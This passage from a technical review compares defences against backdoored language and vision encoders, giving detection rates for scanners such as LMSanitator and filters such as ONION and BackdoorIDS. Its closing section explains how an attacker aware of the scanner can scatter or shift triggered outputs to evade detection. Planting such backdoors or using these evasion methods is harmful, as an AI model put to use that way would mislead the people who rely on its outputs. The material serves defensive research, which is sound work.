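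The list should also include the by-product vectors from combinations of triggers, because a text with two triggers may match one of these better than it matches either planted vector.

### Deleting words that don't fit

ONION removes suspicious words without any information about the backdoor. It uses a second language model to calculate perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text's wording is. A stray "cf" mid-sentence raises the perplexity. Wei and colleagues tested a simplified version, introduced by Xu and colleagues, that deletes every word whose removal lowers the perplexity.

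| Backdoored model and task | ASR without defence | ASR with LMSanitator | ASR with ONION | Accuracy change, LMSanitator | Accuracy change, ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BToP, RoBERTa-base, RTE | 100.0% | 0.6% | 35.7% | −0.6 points | −1.6 points |
| NeuBA, BERT-large, RTE | 11.1% | 9.7% | 10.1% | +0.5 points | −4.4 points |
| POR, RoBERTa-base, RTE | 99.0% | 8.4% | 36.1% | 0.0 points | −1.6 points |
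| POR, RoBERTa-large, Yelp-5 | 86.7% | 23.6% | 66.3% | −0.2 points | −1.2 points |

ONION reduces accuracy on clean texts because names, technical terms and other legitimate words can also raise perplexity. The comparison slightly favours LMSanitator, since its list included every planted vector. But the triggers were rare strings, the easiest kind for ONION to find.

ONION does much worse when the trigger is a natural sentence. Zhao and colleagues tested it on a BERT model adapted to film reviews with P-tuning. ONION reduced the ASR from 99.3% to 20.5% for a rare word, but only from 99.3% to 91.5% for the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". Rewriting every review to fit a fixed sentence structure reduced the ASR for the sentence to 28.9%, but accuracy on clean reviews fell by about ten points.

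ONION's main advantage is that it needs only the text, so a company could use it with an encoder available only through an online interface, where LMSanitator's search is impossible.

### Filtering by confidence

Zhao and colleagues developed PSIM, a filter that rejects a text if a second classifier, trained on random labels, is too confident about it. This training adjusts only a small added part, such as a prompt, and leaves the link between the trigger and the attacker's label intact, so the classifier still gives confident answers on triggered texts. Backdoors survive prompt-tuning for the same reason.

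With a rare-word trigger in BERT, PSIM lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to between 4.7% and 7.9% across full fine-tuning and four lighter methods, and clean accuracy fell by about two points. With the sentence trigger, the ASR was between 9% and 18%, and clean accuracy fell by about six points.

These backdoors targeted a chosen label. A task-agnostic trigger is tied to a vector instead, and a classifier trained on random labels may not be confident about that vector. Kim and colleagues tested PSIM on RoBERTa-base with a POR backdoor, using three tasks and three ways of adapting the model. The ASR was below 1% in four of the nine cases and above 50% in the other five. A user who doesn't know the type of backdoor can't rely on PSIM alone.

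PSIM leaves the shared encoder unchanged, but each task needs its own filter and each text needs an extra pass.

### Training the added layers to resist the trigger

Obliviate, the defence that Kim and colleagues introduced, works during adaptation and adds no computation afterwards. It keeps the encoder frozen and trains LoRA matrices, adapters or prefix-tuning layers with two extra terms in the loss:

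L = L_task + λ₁L_amp + λ₂L_reg

L_task is the usual loss for the task. L_amp is the negative of the total size of the weights in the added layers, so minimising it makes those weights larger. This is meant to give the clean added layers more influence on the output than the backdoored encoder has.

L_reg penalizes the model for focusing its attention on a single token. The CLS output combines information from all the tokens, weighted by attention scores that add up to one. Kim and colleagues found that triggers get unusually high scores. L_reg adds up the L2 norm of the scores in every attention head, which is larger when a few tokens get most of the attention. With four tokens and equal scores of 0.25, the norm is 0.5. If one token has a score of 0.85 and the others have 0.05, it is about 0.85. The training data contain no triggers, but a model that has learned to spread its attention across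 the tokens in clean texts should also give less attention to a trigger.

In a pilot experiment, simply deleting tokens with high attention scores significantly reduced clean accuracy, presumably because important ordinary words also get high scores.

On the nine POR cases, Obliviate reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to between 0.2% and 9.0%, while ONION left it between 13% and 80%. Across three attacks on RoBERTa, Obliviate lowered the average ASR by 83.6% and clean accuracy by 0.78%. It was least effective on film reviews, which have only two labels.

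Kim and colleagues set λ₁ and λ₂ to the largest values that reduced accuracy on validation data by no more than 2%. This limits the loss of ordinary performance, but the user still can't tell whether the backdoor is gone. The user might be able to check by inserting the vectors that LMSanitator saved during its search and seeing whether they still change the label.

### Repairing the encoder's own weights

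Fine-pruning assumes that a backdoor depends on neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activate. The defender runs clean data through the model, deletes the least active neurons and fine-tunes what remains. Deleting neurons weakens the backdoor, and fine-tuning recovers lost accuracy and may weaken the backdoor further. Fine-pruning worked well on the NeuBA spam filter described earlier, but it works less well if the trigger activates the same neurons as ordinary text.

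Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In neural attention distillation, the backdoored model is the student and is trained on clean data to match the teacher's attention.

MIMIC reverses these roles for image encoders trained without labels. The suspect encoder is the teacher, and the student starts with random weights rather than the attacker's. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's features on clean images, where the backdoor is inactive. MIMIC uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, to identify which of the teacher's layers hold the useful knowledge. Several tasks can share the new encoder, although their existing heads and prompts may not fit it.

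Wei and colleagues object that repairing weights requires extra training and storage, which prompt-tuning was meant to avoid. Kim and colleagues add that repairs tend to make an encoder specific to one task, and that purifying it more generally can damage its performance. Repairs may also be temporary, because some backdoors return after pruning or distillation (discussed in a later section).

### Repairing CLIP without changing its encoders

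If the backdoor is in a prompt-tuned CLIP model's meta-network, the defender can retrain that small part. Jindal and colleagues take the perturbation that CLIP-Inspector recovers for the most suspicious class, add it to clean images, and continue prompt-tuning with the correct labels. If the perturbation makes the model label a photograph of a dog as "cat", the extra training teaches the model to label it "dog" again.

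| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 98.48% | 7.61% | 81.76% | 81.35% |
| BadCLIP, adaptive version | 64.35% | 4.23% | 81.62% | 81.04% |
| Blended | 99.73% | 7.64% | 81.69% | 81.69% |
| SIBA | 66.30% | 5.76% | 75.91% | 77.93% |
| WaNet | 92.99% | 5.27% | 82.08% | 82.11% |
| Average | 84.37% | 6.10% | 80.61% | 80.82% |

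Each row averages results over ten datasets. The adaptive version is a weaker backdoor designed to resist the scanner. Excluding the adaptive version, the average attack success rate (ASR) falls from 89.4% to 6.6%.

The repair also works when the recovered perturbation looks nothing like the trigger, as the results for Blended and WaNet show. However, the scan has to identify the right class, because otherwise the model learns to ignore a perturbation that may have little to do with the attacker's trigger. Unlike the scan, the repair needs a small set of labelled images from the task.

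*Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024; not the Zhang who introduced NeuBA) describes a different repair for when CLIP's image encoder itself has the backdoor. The method freezes the encoder and trains extra vectors in its later layers, so that the model classifies clean images correctly while its internal features differ as much as possible from those of the original backdoored encoder. To do both, the model has to keep the features that help with the task and drop the rest, which should include its response to the trigger.

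The method, called RVPT, trains 0.27% as many parameters as CLIP has and uses 16 labelled images per class. Zhang and colleagues tested it on BadCLIP, an attack on CLIP's encoders that is unrelated to the meta-network attack of the same name. On ImageNet, RVPT reduced the ASR from 99.83% to 2.76%, and clean accuracy rose from 61.3% to 61.8%. CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole model, left the ASR at 89.70% and reduced clean accuracy to 57.6%. Ordinary visual prompt-tuning doesn't remove the backdoor, so the second aim is essential.

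After repair with RVPT, the model classified 53.9% of triggered images correctly, compared with 0.2% before and 55.3% for a clean model. But dropping features can make CLIP less versatile. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, clean accuracy fell from 31% to 17%. The frozen encoder can still be used for other tasks, but each task is safest with its own repaired prompt.

### Filtering images before they reach a vision encoder

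Several filters look for a trigger in an image by checking how the encoder responds to the image. One of them, DeDe, trains a decoder to rebuild images from their embeddings. If a trigger makes the encoder represent a photo of a dog as a banana, the rebuilt image will differ from the original, and DeDe flags any image with a large enough difference.

*BackdoorIDS* describes a filter that needs no training or extra images. It divides an image into 256 patches and hides them one by one in random order. A clean image's embedding changes gradually, while a triggered image's embedding hardly changes until enough of the trigger is hidden, then jumps, because the trigger determines almost all of it. The filter groups the embeddings from the first three-quarters of this sequence and flags the image if they form more than one cluster. It uses the distances between the first five embeddings to set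 how close two embeddings must be to be grouped together.

| Encoder and attack | Triggered images caught, DeDe | Clean images flagged, DeDe | Triggered images caught, BackdoorIDS | Clean images flagged, BackdoorIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, BadEncoder | 89.0% | 18.5% | 95.8% | 17.4% |
| ResNet-34, DRUPE | 69.9% | 20.9% | 82.8% | 19.2% |
| CLIP ResNet-50, BadCLIP | 70.2% | 25.3% | 93.1% | 28.4% |
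| CLIP vision transformer, BadCLIP | 55.1% | 28.0% | 95.8% | 25.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5, BadVision | 7.0% | 29.7% | 97.0% | 23.8% |

BackdoorIDS catches most triggered images, but its false alarms are a serious problem. In these tests, 5% of the images had triggers. At that rate, 10,000 images for the CLIP vision transformer would include 500 triggered ones. The filter would catch 479 of them and also flag about 2,450 clean images. More than four-fifths of its alarms would be false, and the share would be higher in a service that is rarely attacked. If every flagged clean image counts as an error, accuracy falls from 61.4% to 46.9%.

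A user can reduce false alarms by making the filter's clustering more tolerant, but the filter will then miss some triggers. Flagged images could also go to a person or a slower check instead of being rejected. The filter takes about 0.03 seconds per image on the small ResNets, 0.2 seconds on CLIP and 3.2 seconds on LLaVA-1.5, which takes almost ten seconds to respond.

*DEFUSE* also rebuilds images, but it compares them with the originals by meaning instead of by pixels. It adapts a pretrained image generator to work from the suspect encoder's embeddings, then uses a second, trusted encoder to measure how similar the original and rebuilt images are. If the original shows a dog, the rebuilt image can change the dog's pose or background and still pass, but it fails if it shows a banana instead.

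Against seven attacks, DEFUSE caught between 75.5% and 98.0% of triggered images, and between 77.0% and 92.3% of the images it flagged had triggers. For the weakest filters in the comparison, about half of the flagged images had triggers, which suggests that half the test images were triggered. If so, DEFUSE flagged roughly 8% to 23% of clean images. DeDe did much worse. Against one attack it caught 96.2% of triggered images, but only 50.6% of the images it flagged had triggers, so it must have flagged nearly all the clean images too. *DEFUSE* attributes this to image size, since DeDe's developers used images of 64 by 64 pixels and this test used 224 by 224.

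DEFUSE can also pass the rebuilt image to the classifier instead of rejecting the original. For two attacks on CLIP, this reduced the attack success rate from 95.2% to 8.0% and from 88.9% to 0%. However, the classifier labelled only 22.0% and 28.4% of the rebuilt images correctly.

All three filters work only if the trigger substantially changes the encoder's embedding, so they are poorly suited to a backdoor in a CLIP meta-network, where triggered and clean images have similar embeddings.

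## Why one scanner gives different results on different architectures

Against the same attacks, LMSanitator correctly classified 98.0% of BERT-base models but only 85.4% of RoBERTa-large models. RoBERTa-base (94.6%) and BERT-large (93.3%) were in between. Wei and colleagues scanned 240 models of each architecture, half of them backdoored.

| Encoder | Judged correctly (of 240) | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
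|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 205 | 85.4% | 80.4% to 89.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 227 | 94.6% | 91.0% to 96.8% |
| BERT-large | 224 | 93.3% | 89.4% to 95.9% |
| BERT-base | 235 | 97.9% | 95.2% to 99.1% |

The counts for BERT-base give 97.9%, slightly below the published figure. RoBERTa-large is clearly the hardest of the four, but chance could explain the gap between RoBERTa-base and BERT-large. The true intervals are probably a little wider, because this calculation treats every scan as independent even though the same clean model could appear in the tests for several attacks.

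The averages hide larger differences between attacks. The next table shows how many of the 30 backdoored models for each attack LMSanitator missed, and how many of the 120 clean models it flagged.

| Encoder | POR (CLS) | NeuBA (CLS) | BToP (MASK) | POR variant (ordinary tokens) | All misses | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 2 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 27 | 8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
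| BERT-large | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| BERT-base | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

On RoBERTa-large, the scanner missed 13 of 30 backdoors in the ordinary token outputs but only one of 30 in the MASK output. The confidence intervals for these miss rates, 27% to 61% and 1% to 17%, don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller differences, such as zero misses versus three, could easily be due to chance, because the intervals overlap (0% to 11% for zero misses out of 30 and 3% to 26% for three).

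### Is it the size of the model?

Wei and colleagues conclude that LMSanitator tends to miss backdoors in large models and raise false alarms on base models. They take this as a sign that larger models are harder to search.

The counts support only the claim about misses. The scanner missed 35 backdoored large models and five backdoored base models. It flagged 16 clean large models and 13 clean base models, so false alarms were no more common on base models. False alarms differed more by family, with 21 on RoBERTa models and eight on BERT models. All 13 false alarms on base models were on RoBERTa-base.

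Even the misses depend on more than model size. Of the 35 misses on large models, 27 were on RoBERTa-large and eight were on BERT-large. BERT-base had five, and chance could easily produce the difference between the two BERT models.

Wei and colleagues advise using more restarts on large models and fewer on small ones. Fewer restarts would make sense for RoBERTa-base, where the scanner missed no backdoors but flagged 13 clean models. On BERT-base, it raised no false alarms but missed five backdoors, so fewer restarts could only make the results worse. On RoBERTa-large, more restarts would probably catch more backdoors but also add to the eight false alarms.

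### Twelve architectures

The comparison with PICCOLO on POR backdoors used one encoder from each of twelve architectures. Wei and colleagues ran each scanner 20 times per encoder, dividing PICCOLO's runs equally among the news classifier's four labels. A run converges if its loss falls low enough to count as a result, whether or not the result is part of the backdoor. PICCOLO converged in only eight of its 240 runs.

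| Encoder | PICCOLO runs that converged (of 20) | LMSanitator runs that converged (of 20) | Planted vectors LMSanitator found (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| BERT-large | 0 | 15 | 4 |
| BERT-base | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| DeBERTa-large | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| DeBERTa-base | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ALBERT-large | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ALBERT-base | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ERNIE-large | 0 | 2 | 2 |
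| ERNIE-base | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| XLNet-large | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| XLNet-base | 1 | 20 | 2 |

On both XLNet models, every LMSanitator run converged, but the 20 runs found only two of the six planted vectors. The other runs must have returned to the same vectors, found combinations of triggers or produced false candidates. Detecting a backdoor in XLNet is therefore easy, but finding the full list of vectors needed for monitoring is hard. Both tasks are hard on RoBERTa-large, where four runs converged and found one planted vector between them.

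The large model had more convergent runs than the base model in three of the six families, the same number in two and fewer in one. These results don't fit the idea that larger models are harder to search. However, each row describes a single encoder, so an unusually strong or weak backdoor could change that row's result.

PICCOLO's convergence did seem to depend on model size. Four of the five models on which it converged were small, including ALBERT-large, which is smaller than BERT-base despite its name. The exception was XLNet-large.

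### Flat loss surfaces

On RoBERTa-large, the loss is so flat that each attempt has about a 5% chance of finding a single planted vector. In a separate test with one planted vector per model, Wei and colleagues detected 77% of backdoors with word triggers and 80% of those with phrase triggers, close to the 79% expected from 30 independent attempts.

The same test found every backdoor in BERT-large, which has as many layers and outputs as RoBERTa-large, so size alone cannot explain the flat loss. RoBERTa-base, which is half as deep, had a detection rate of 97%. It also needed the automatic change in learning rate, while BERT-base did not. The flat loss therefore seems to be a problem of the RoBERTa family that gets worse with size. This is an inference from a few success rates, since nobody has measured the gradients across architectures.

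More planted vectors should make a backdoor easier to find. With two vectors and a 5% chance of finding each, 30 attempts should detect about 95% of the RoBERTa-large models. The measured rates were 83% for words and 93% for phrases. With six vectors, detection should be almost certain, but the scanner missed two of 30 POR models. Some encoders must be much harder to search than average, and extra attempts will help less on those.

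### Tokenisers and rare words

The same trigger can be a different number of tokens in different models. ALBERT's tokeniser, for example, splits "tq" into a word-boundary mark and two letters. Limited evidence suggests that triggers with more tokens are easier to find. On RoBERTa-large, phrases were slightly easier to detect than single words, perhaps because part of a phrase was enough to activate the backdoor. It is also plausible that more tokens make a trigger harder to find, because several inserted vectors have to be right at once, but this remains a conjecture.

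Tokenisers cannot explain the largest difference in the results. RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large use the same tokeniser, but LMSanitator missed no backdoors in one and 27 in the other.

The trigger's frequency may matter more. Wei and colleagues planted POR backdoors with triggers from different frequency ranges, using 30 models of each architecture per range. On RoBERTa-large, LMSanitator detected 77% of backdoors whose trigger word made up less than 0.01% of the text, and 93% of those with more common triggers. On the other three architectures, it detected at least 97% in every range.

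They conjecture that rare words lie at the edge of the embedding space, so a search that starts from other words has further to go to reach them. The choice of starting points may add to the problem. Each restart begins 70 rows further down the embedding table, so 30 restarts all begin within the first 2,037 rows. RoBERTa's vocabulary lists tokens roughly from most to least frequent, so these starting points are all common tokens. Starting some runs from random rows would be an easy test of this.

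### The output that the attacker corrupts

POR attacks the CLS output, and a closely related variant attacks the outputs for ordinary tokens. On RoBERTa-large, the scanner missed two backdoors in the CLS output and 13 in the ordinary token outputs. On each BERT model, it missed none in the CLS output and three in the ordinary token outputs. The choice of output therefore affects how many backdoors the scanner misses, but the reason is unclear. The variant has to make the model produce the planted vector at every position in the text, which may be harder both for the attacker to achieve and for the scanner to find.

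The choice of output to scan also explains only part of the difference. LMSanitator missed far more NeuBA backdoors than POR backdoors, even though both attacks corrupt the CLS output and LMSanitator scanned that output with the same settings for both.

### Settings chosen for each architecture

For LMSanitator, Wei and colleagues set the minimum shift in the encoder's output separately for each architecture. They also chose different settings for detecting a backdoor and for finding all its vectors.

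| Encoder | Minimum shift (MSE), detection | Initial learning rate, detection | Minimum shift (MSE), full search | Initial learning rate, full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| BERT-large | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| BERT-base | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.005 |

RoBERTa-base had the strictest minimum shift for detection and a slightly stricter diversity threshold than the others. It still had the most false alarms, so lenient thresholds were not the cause. Clean RoBERTa-base models may produce more backdoor-like outputs.

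Five shadow models per architecture is a small sample for choosing these settings. Settings that miss a fifth of all backdoors would still catch the backdoors in all five shadow models about a third of the time. Wei and colleagues do not report results using the same settings for every architecture, so nobody knows how much of the difference between architectures is due to calibration.

Other scanners have the same difficulty. CLIBE changes a language model's internal layers instead of its input, and it limits the size of those changes. Its developers set the limit at 2.0 for BERT and 1.1 for RoBERTa. When Li and colleagues tried the original limit on Qwen3, the search diverged, because Qwen3's largest weights are about nine times the size of BERT's. They reduced the limit to 0.5 for all four models in their study. Even then, on film reviews, CLIBE flagged all ten clean Flan-T5-small models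 and none of the ten clean Qwen3-0.6B models.

Settings can also fail to carry over between collections of models. Reese and colleagues took detectors from three TrojAI image rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, and ran them on the models from the other two rounds. One team's December detectors did well on the December models but poorly on the other two sets. The Purdue team's detectors carried over better with each round, which suggests that practice on more varied models helps.

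### Convolution and attention

Reese and colleagues found that architecture generally had little effect on scanner performance in TrojAI's September 2022 image round, but three of the six teams they analysed had large differences between architectures. ResNets use convolution, which combines neighbouring parts of an image, while vision transformers use attention, which can connect distant parts directly. This could make a scanner do well on one type and badly on the other.

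| Team | MobileNet v2 (convolution) | ResNet-50 (convolution) | Vision transformer (attention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI | 77% | 88% | 83% |
| Indiana University | 67% | 95% | 77% |
| SRI International | 84% | 83% | 76% |

Each percentage is the share of models that a team's detectors judged correctly. Reese and colleagues say that newer architectures such as the vision transformer were harder than ResNet-50. But for two of the teams, MobileNet was harder still, and the Indiana team's largest gap was between two convolutional networks. If the round's 216 models were evenly divided among the architectures, each figure is based on 72 models and could be off by about ten points. The published margins are narrower, apparently because each pairing of a detector with a model was counted as a separate test.

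Results from other scanners are just as mixed. MNTD usually recognised the BADBONE backdoors in BiT-M but almost never recognised the single-class ones in the two ResNets, although all three models are convolutional. Among the input filters, BackdoorIDS did slightly worse on CLIP's ResNet-50 than on its vision transformer, while DeDe did better on the ResNet-50. Convolution may weaken a filter that hides image patches one at a time, but it doesn't make encoders harder to protect in general.

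The location of the adapted part has a more predictable effect, since a scanner that examines only the encoder misses a meta-network backdoor on any architecture. Location also limits comparisons between studies. POR and similar attacks retrain the encoder, whereas Li and colleagues planted their backdoors with LoRA, changing only two kinds of attention matrix. If a scanner's results differ between BERT in one study and Qwen3 in the other, the architecture may therefore not be the only cause.

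### Some backdoors are weaker to begin with

Architectures are hard to compare mainly because the attacks don't work equally well on all of them. Wei and colleagues could not get NeuBA to train successfully on DeBERTa-large or either ERNIE model, even after adjusting the balance between its two training objectives. BToP requires a model that predicts masked words, so it doesn't work directly on XLNet. For the main detection test, they replaced any model whose backdoor had not trained fully, until they had 30 models for each attack and architecture. This removed the failed backdoors, but the remaining ones can still differ in strength.

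Their separate measurements of attack success suggest that they did. The next table averages the attack success rate over six classification tasks for NeuBA and POR, and over two name-recognition tasks for the POR variant. It also repeats the number of backdoors that LMSanitator missed.

| Encoder | NeuBA success | NeuBA missed (of 30) | POR success | POR missed (of 30) | POR variant success | POR variant missed (of 30) |
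|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 53% | 11 | 84% | 2 | 72% | 13 |
| BERT-large | 62% | 5 | 67% | 0 | 62% | 3 |
| BERT-base | 82% | 2 | 83% | 0 | 66% | 3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 90% | 0 | 93% | 0 | 92% | 0 |

For NeuBA, the less often the attack worked on an architecture, the more often the scanner missed it, across all four architectures. The 11 misses on RoBERTa-large may therefore be due more to a weak backdoor than to a weak scanner. However, with only four architectures, this pattern would occur by chance one time in 24, and the success rates come from different encoders than the detection results.

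The pattern doesn't hold for the other attacks. POR was weakest on BERT-large, yet LMSanitator found all of its backdoors there. The POR variant worked better on RoBERTa-large than on either BERT model, but LMSanitator missed far more of its backdoors there (13). Those misses are the best evidence that RoBERTa-large is itself hard to scan.

Attack success is an imperfect measure of strength because it depends on which labels the planted vectors happen to get. POR changed only 19% of BERT-large's star ratings, but the encoder may still have produced the planted vectors very accurately. If all six vectors get the same rating, reviews that already have that rating won't change.

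### Results when attack success is similar

Li and colleagues controlled for attack strength more carefully in their tests of CSO, the scanner that penalises words typical of the target class. They adjusted the share of poisoned training data for each model, aiming for an attack success rate above 80% for the weaker backdoors and above 95% for the stronger ones. They used two sizes each of Flan-T5 and Qwen3, and two tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and sorting questions from Yahoo! Answers into seven topics.

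Each cell below gives the number of stronger backdoors detected, out of 40, followed by the number of clean models flagged, out of 10.

| Model and task | CSO, real tokens | CSO, embeddings | PICCOLO | DBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small, reviews | 39 / 0 | 39 / 1 | 31 / 0 | 12 / 7 |
| Flan-T5-large, reviews | 37 / 2 | 32 / 1 | 27 / 6 | 31 / 8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reviews | 39 / 1 | 39 / 1 | 37 / 0 | 12 / 10 |
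| Qwen3-4B, reviews | 37 / 0 | 32 / 1 | 25 / 0 | 19 / 4 |
| Flan-T5-small, questions | 38 / 0 | 35 / 0 | 19 / 2 | 15 / 6 |
| Flan-T5-large, questions | 37 / 1 | 35 / 3 | 8 / 0 | 9 / 1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, questions | 40 / 0 | 34 / 1 | 7 / 0 | 5 / 9 |
| Qwen3-4B, questions | 38 / 1 | 35 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 15 / 9 |

On film reviews, the stronger backdoors in Flan-T5-large and both Qwen3 models had average success rates of at least 98.6%, but PICCOLO detected 37 of 40 in the smaller Qwen3 model and only 25 of 40 in the larger one. Attack success therefore cannot explain every difference between architectures. The faster version of CSO also found fewer film-review backdoors in the larger model of each family, 32 compared with 39 in the smaller one. On the seven-topic task, model size made almost no difference to how many it found.

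The task affected PICCOLO's results even more than the architecture did. On Qwen3-4B, PICCOLO detected 25 backdoors in review classifiers but only one in question classifiers. A scanner that looks reliable on one model may therefore fail on the same model when the task has more labels.

CSO with real tokens consistently found between 37 and 40 backdoors. This may be partly because CSO's developers calibrate it for each model by choosing which internal layer to examine. They chose layer 18 of 28 for Qwen3-0.6B, layer 22 of 36 for Qwen3-4B, the sixth decoder block for Flan-T5-large, and the fourth for Flan-T5-small. PICCOLO and DBS had fixed settings for all four models.

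### Architecture in the TrojAI text rounds

Reese and colleagues examined how a model's properties affected the accuracy of TrojAI's detectors. For each detector, they trained a decision tree to predict from a model's properties whether the detector would judge it correctly, then estimated how much each property contributed to the prediction. In several rounds, including question answering in September 2021 and a mixed text round in January 2022, the architecture changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points. In three other analyses, the encoder made a clear difference:

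- In sentiment classification (April 2021), detectors were right about 84.8% of models using DistilBERT embeddings and 89.7% of the others.
- In name recognition (May 2021), they were right about 78.3% of models using BERT embeddings and 86.8% of the others.
- In question answering (August 2023), they were right about 74.1% of TinyRoBERTa models and 93.8% of MobileBERT models. The remaining architecture works out at about 82%.

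These figures probably understate how much an ordinary scanner's results would vary, because the analysis normally included only detectors with an AUROC of at least 0.85. For one object-detection round, Reese and colleagues also included weaker detectors, which were about three times as sensitive to the models' properties.

The effect of architecture is also hard to separate from that of training. In the August 2023 round, detectors correctly classified 91.0% of models with a higher training loss and 78.2% of those with a lower one. If TinyRoBERTa models tended to reach a lower loss, the two effects may partly be the same. The trigger can matter far more than either. In the January 2022 round, where architecture had almost no effect, detectors correctly classified only 32% of models with one type of phrase trigger, compared with 86% of the rest.

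### A comparison that would separate the causes

A fair comparison would first match the strength of the backdoors inside the encoder. For each trigger, researchers could measure how close the outputs come to the planted vector and how much they vary between texts, and then compare only encoders with similar values. This avoids relying on attack success, which depends on the labels of a particular task. The remaining causes could then be tested one at a time:

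1. **Search or thresholds.** Start a run from the embeddings of the real trigger. If LMSanitator rejects the result, its thresholds are wrong for that encoder. If it accepts the result but ordinary restarts never get there, the search is at fault.
2. **Calibration.** Scan every encoder with one common set of settings, then with settings tuned on equal numbers of shadow models for each attack.
3. **Tokeniser.** Use triggers that every tokeniser keeps whole, then triggers that some of them split.
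4. **Output.** Plant the same attack in the CLS, MASK and ordinary token outputs, and scan each one.
5. **Size.** Compare base and large models from the same family, which share a tokeniser.

The groups would also have to be larger. Distinguishing a miss rate of 5% from one of 15% with reasonable confidence takes about 140 backdoored models per group, and Wei and colleagues had 30. Poisoning RoBERTa-large took them up to 70 minutes per model on a consumer graphics card. At that rate, 140 models would take about a week to poison and another day and a half to scan.

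## What happens when the attacker knows the scanner

Wei and colleagues presented LMSanitator at a security conference in February 2024 and published its code, so an attacker can use it to scan a backdoored encoder before uploading it. Jindal and colleagues plan to share CLIP-Inspector's code with security researchers before making it public, but their paper already describes the method in detail. A realistic test of a scanner must therefore include adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows which scanner the defender will use.

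Every scanner relies on an assumption about how a backdoor behaves, and an adaptive attacker tries to make that assumption false. Doing so often makes the backdoor weaker or less predictable, so a scanner that misses some adaptive attacks can still be useful if evading it degrades the backdoor enough.

### Outputs that are abnormal and alike

LMSanitator assumes that a trigger moves the encoder's outputs far from normal and makes them almost identical. Wei and colleagues tested four ways to evade it.

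The simplest way for an attacker to try to evade the scanner is to plant fewer vectors, which gives the search fewer chances to succeed. Detection on RoBERTa-large was 77% to 80% with one planted vector, compared with 93% with six.

However, a single vector leads to a single label, which the attacker can't choose. Suppose each vector is equally likely to get any label. In a spam filter with two labels, one vector has a 50% chance of producing "legitimate", and with six vectors there is a 98% chance that at least one does. On RoBERTa-large, the chance of both evading the scanner and getting the desired label is about 11% with one vector and 7% with six. If the classifier has four labels, both figures are about 6%, so the attacker gains nothing by planting fewer vectors.

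The second attack scatters the outputs for triggered texts so that they are no longer alike. Wei and colleagues tried five strengths of scattering with POR and five with BToP, using 30 RoBERTa-base encoders for each. They measured the ASR on news articles with four topics. They also measured a targeted ASR, which counts only cases where a trigger produces the label the attacker expects from it.

| Attack, from least to most scattered | ASR | Targeted ASR | Backdoored encoders detected | Clean accuracy |
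|---|---|---|---|---|
| POR, 1 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 92% |
| POR, 2 | 99% | 97% | 100% | 90% |
| POR, 3 | 78% | 38% | 50% | 89% |
| POR, 4 | 41% | 18% | 3% | 88% |
| POR, 5 | 21% | 10% | 0% | 85% |
| BToP, 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| BToP, 2 | 99% | 91% | 93% | 87% |
| BToP, 3 | 86% | 52% | 63% | 87% |
| BToP, 4 | 32% | 14% | 0% | 85% |
| BToP, 5 | 17% | 9% | 0% | 82% |

Scattering the encoder's outputs for triggered texts to evade the scanner weakens the attack, because the attacker needs those outputs to be similar to control the label. Scattered outputs fall on different sides of the classification head's boundaries, so triggered texts no longer all get the same label, and some keep their correct one.

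In the third row for each attack, the backdoor often works and often escapes detection. The ASR figures are averages over 30 encoders, so the encoders that LMSanitator missed could be the ones with the weakest backdoors. But even if the attack always worked on the 15 POR encoders that LMSanitator detected, the 15 it missed would need an average ASR of 56% to bring the overall average to 78%. The same calculation for BToP gives at least 62% for the 11 missed encoders. It gives no useful minimum for targeted ASR, which could be close to zero in the missed encoders.

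Wei and colleagues conclude that LMSanitator is robust to adaptive attacks. That conclusion is reasonable when the attacker needs a particular label out of several, but less so when any wrong label will do. A spam filter has only two labels, so any mistake on a spam message lets the message through. They didn't test scattering on a spam filter, so how much it would help an attacker there is unknown.

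They also point to the loss of clean accuracy as a drawback for the attacker. But at intermediate levels of scattering, accuracy is only one to three points lower than with the least scattering, and a user with no clean encoder to compare against would be unlikely to notice. They ran this test only on RoBERTa-base, where LMSanitator had missed none of the ordinary backdoors. It could do worse on RoBERTa-large.

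The other two tests are in the paper's appendix. One makes the outputs for triggered texts more similar to normal outputs, so the trigger no longer causes a large shift. LMSanitator detected more encoders in this test than in the scattering test. When the ASR of POR fell to 40%, LMSanitator detected 60% of the encoders, compared with 3% at a similar ASR under scattering. In its most extreme version, BToP kept an ASR of 84% and a targeted ASR of 61%, and LMSanitator detected 77% of the encoders. Clean accuracy hardly changed in either case, so although this attack is less effective than scattering, it is harder to notice from accuracy.

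The last test uses common words as triggers. If the defender's sentences already contain the trigger, the reference outputs will be abnormal too, and the search will find no large difference. LMSanitator's detection rate stayed high for common triggers, as the earlier results by word frequency showed. But Wei and colleagues could not train backdoors on single words from the most frequent group, so they combined those words into phrases, which can be rare even when each word is common. The defender's 2,000 sentences may therefore have contained few triggers, in which case the test produced few of the abnormal reference outputs it was designed to examine.

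### Near-copies of the trigger that also work

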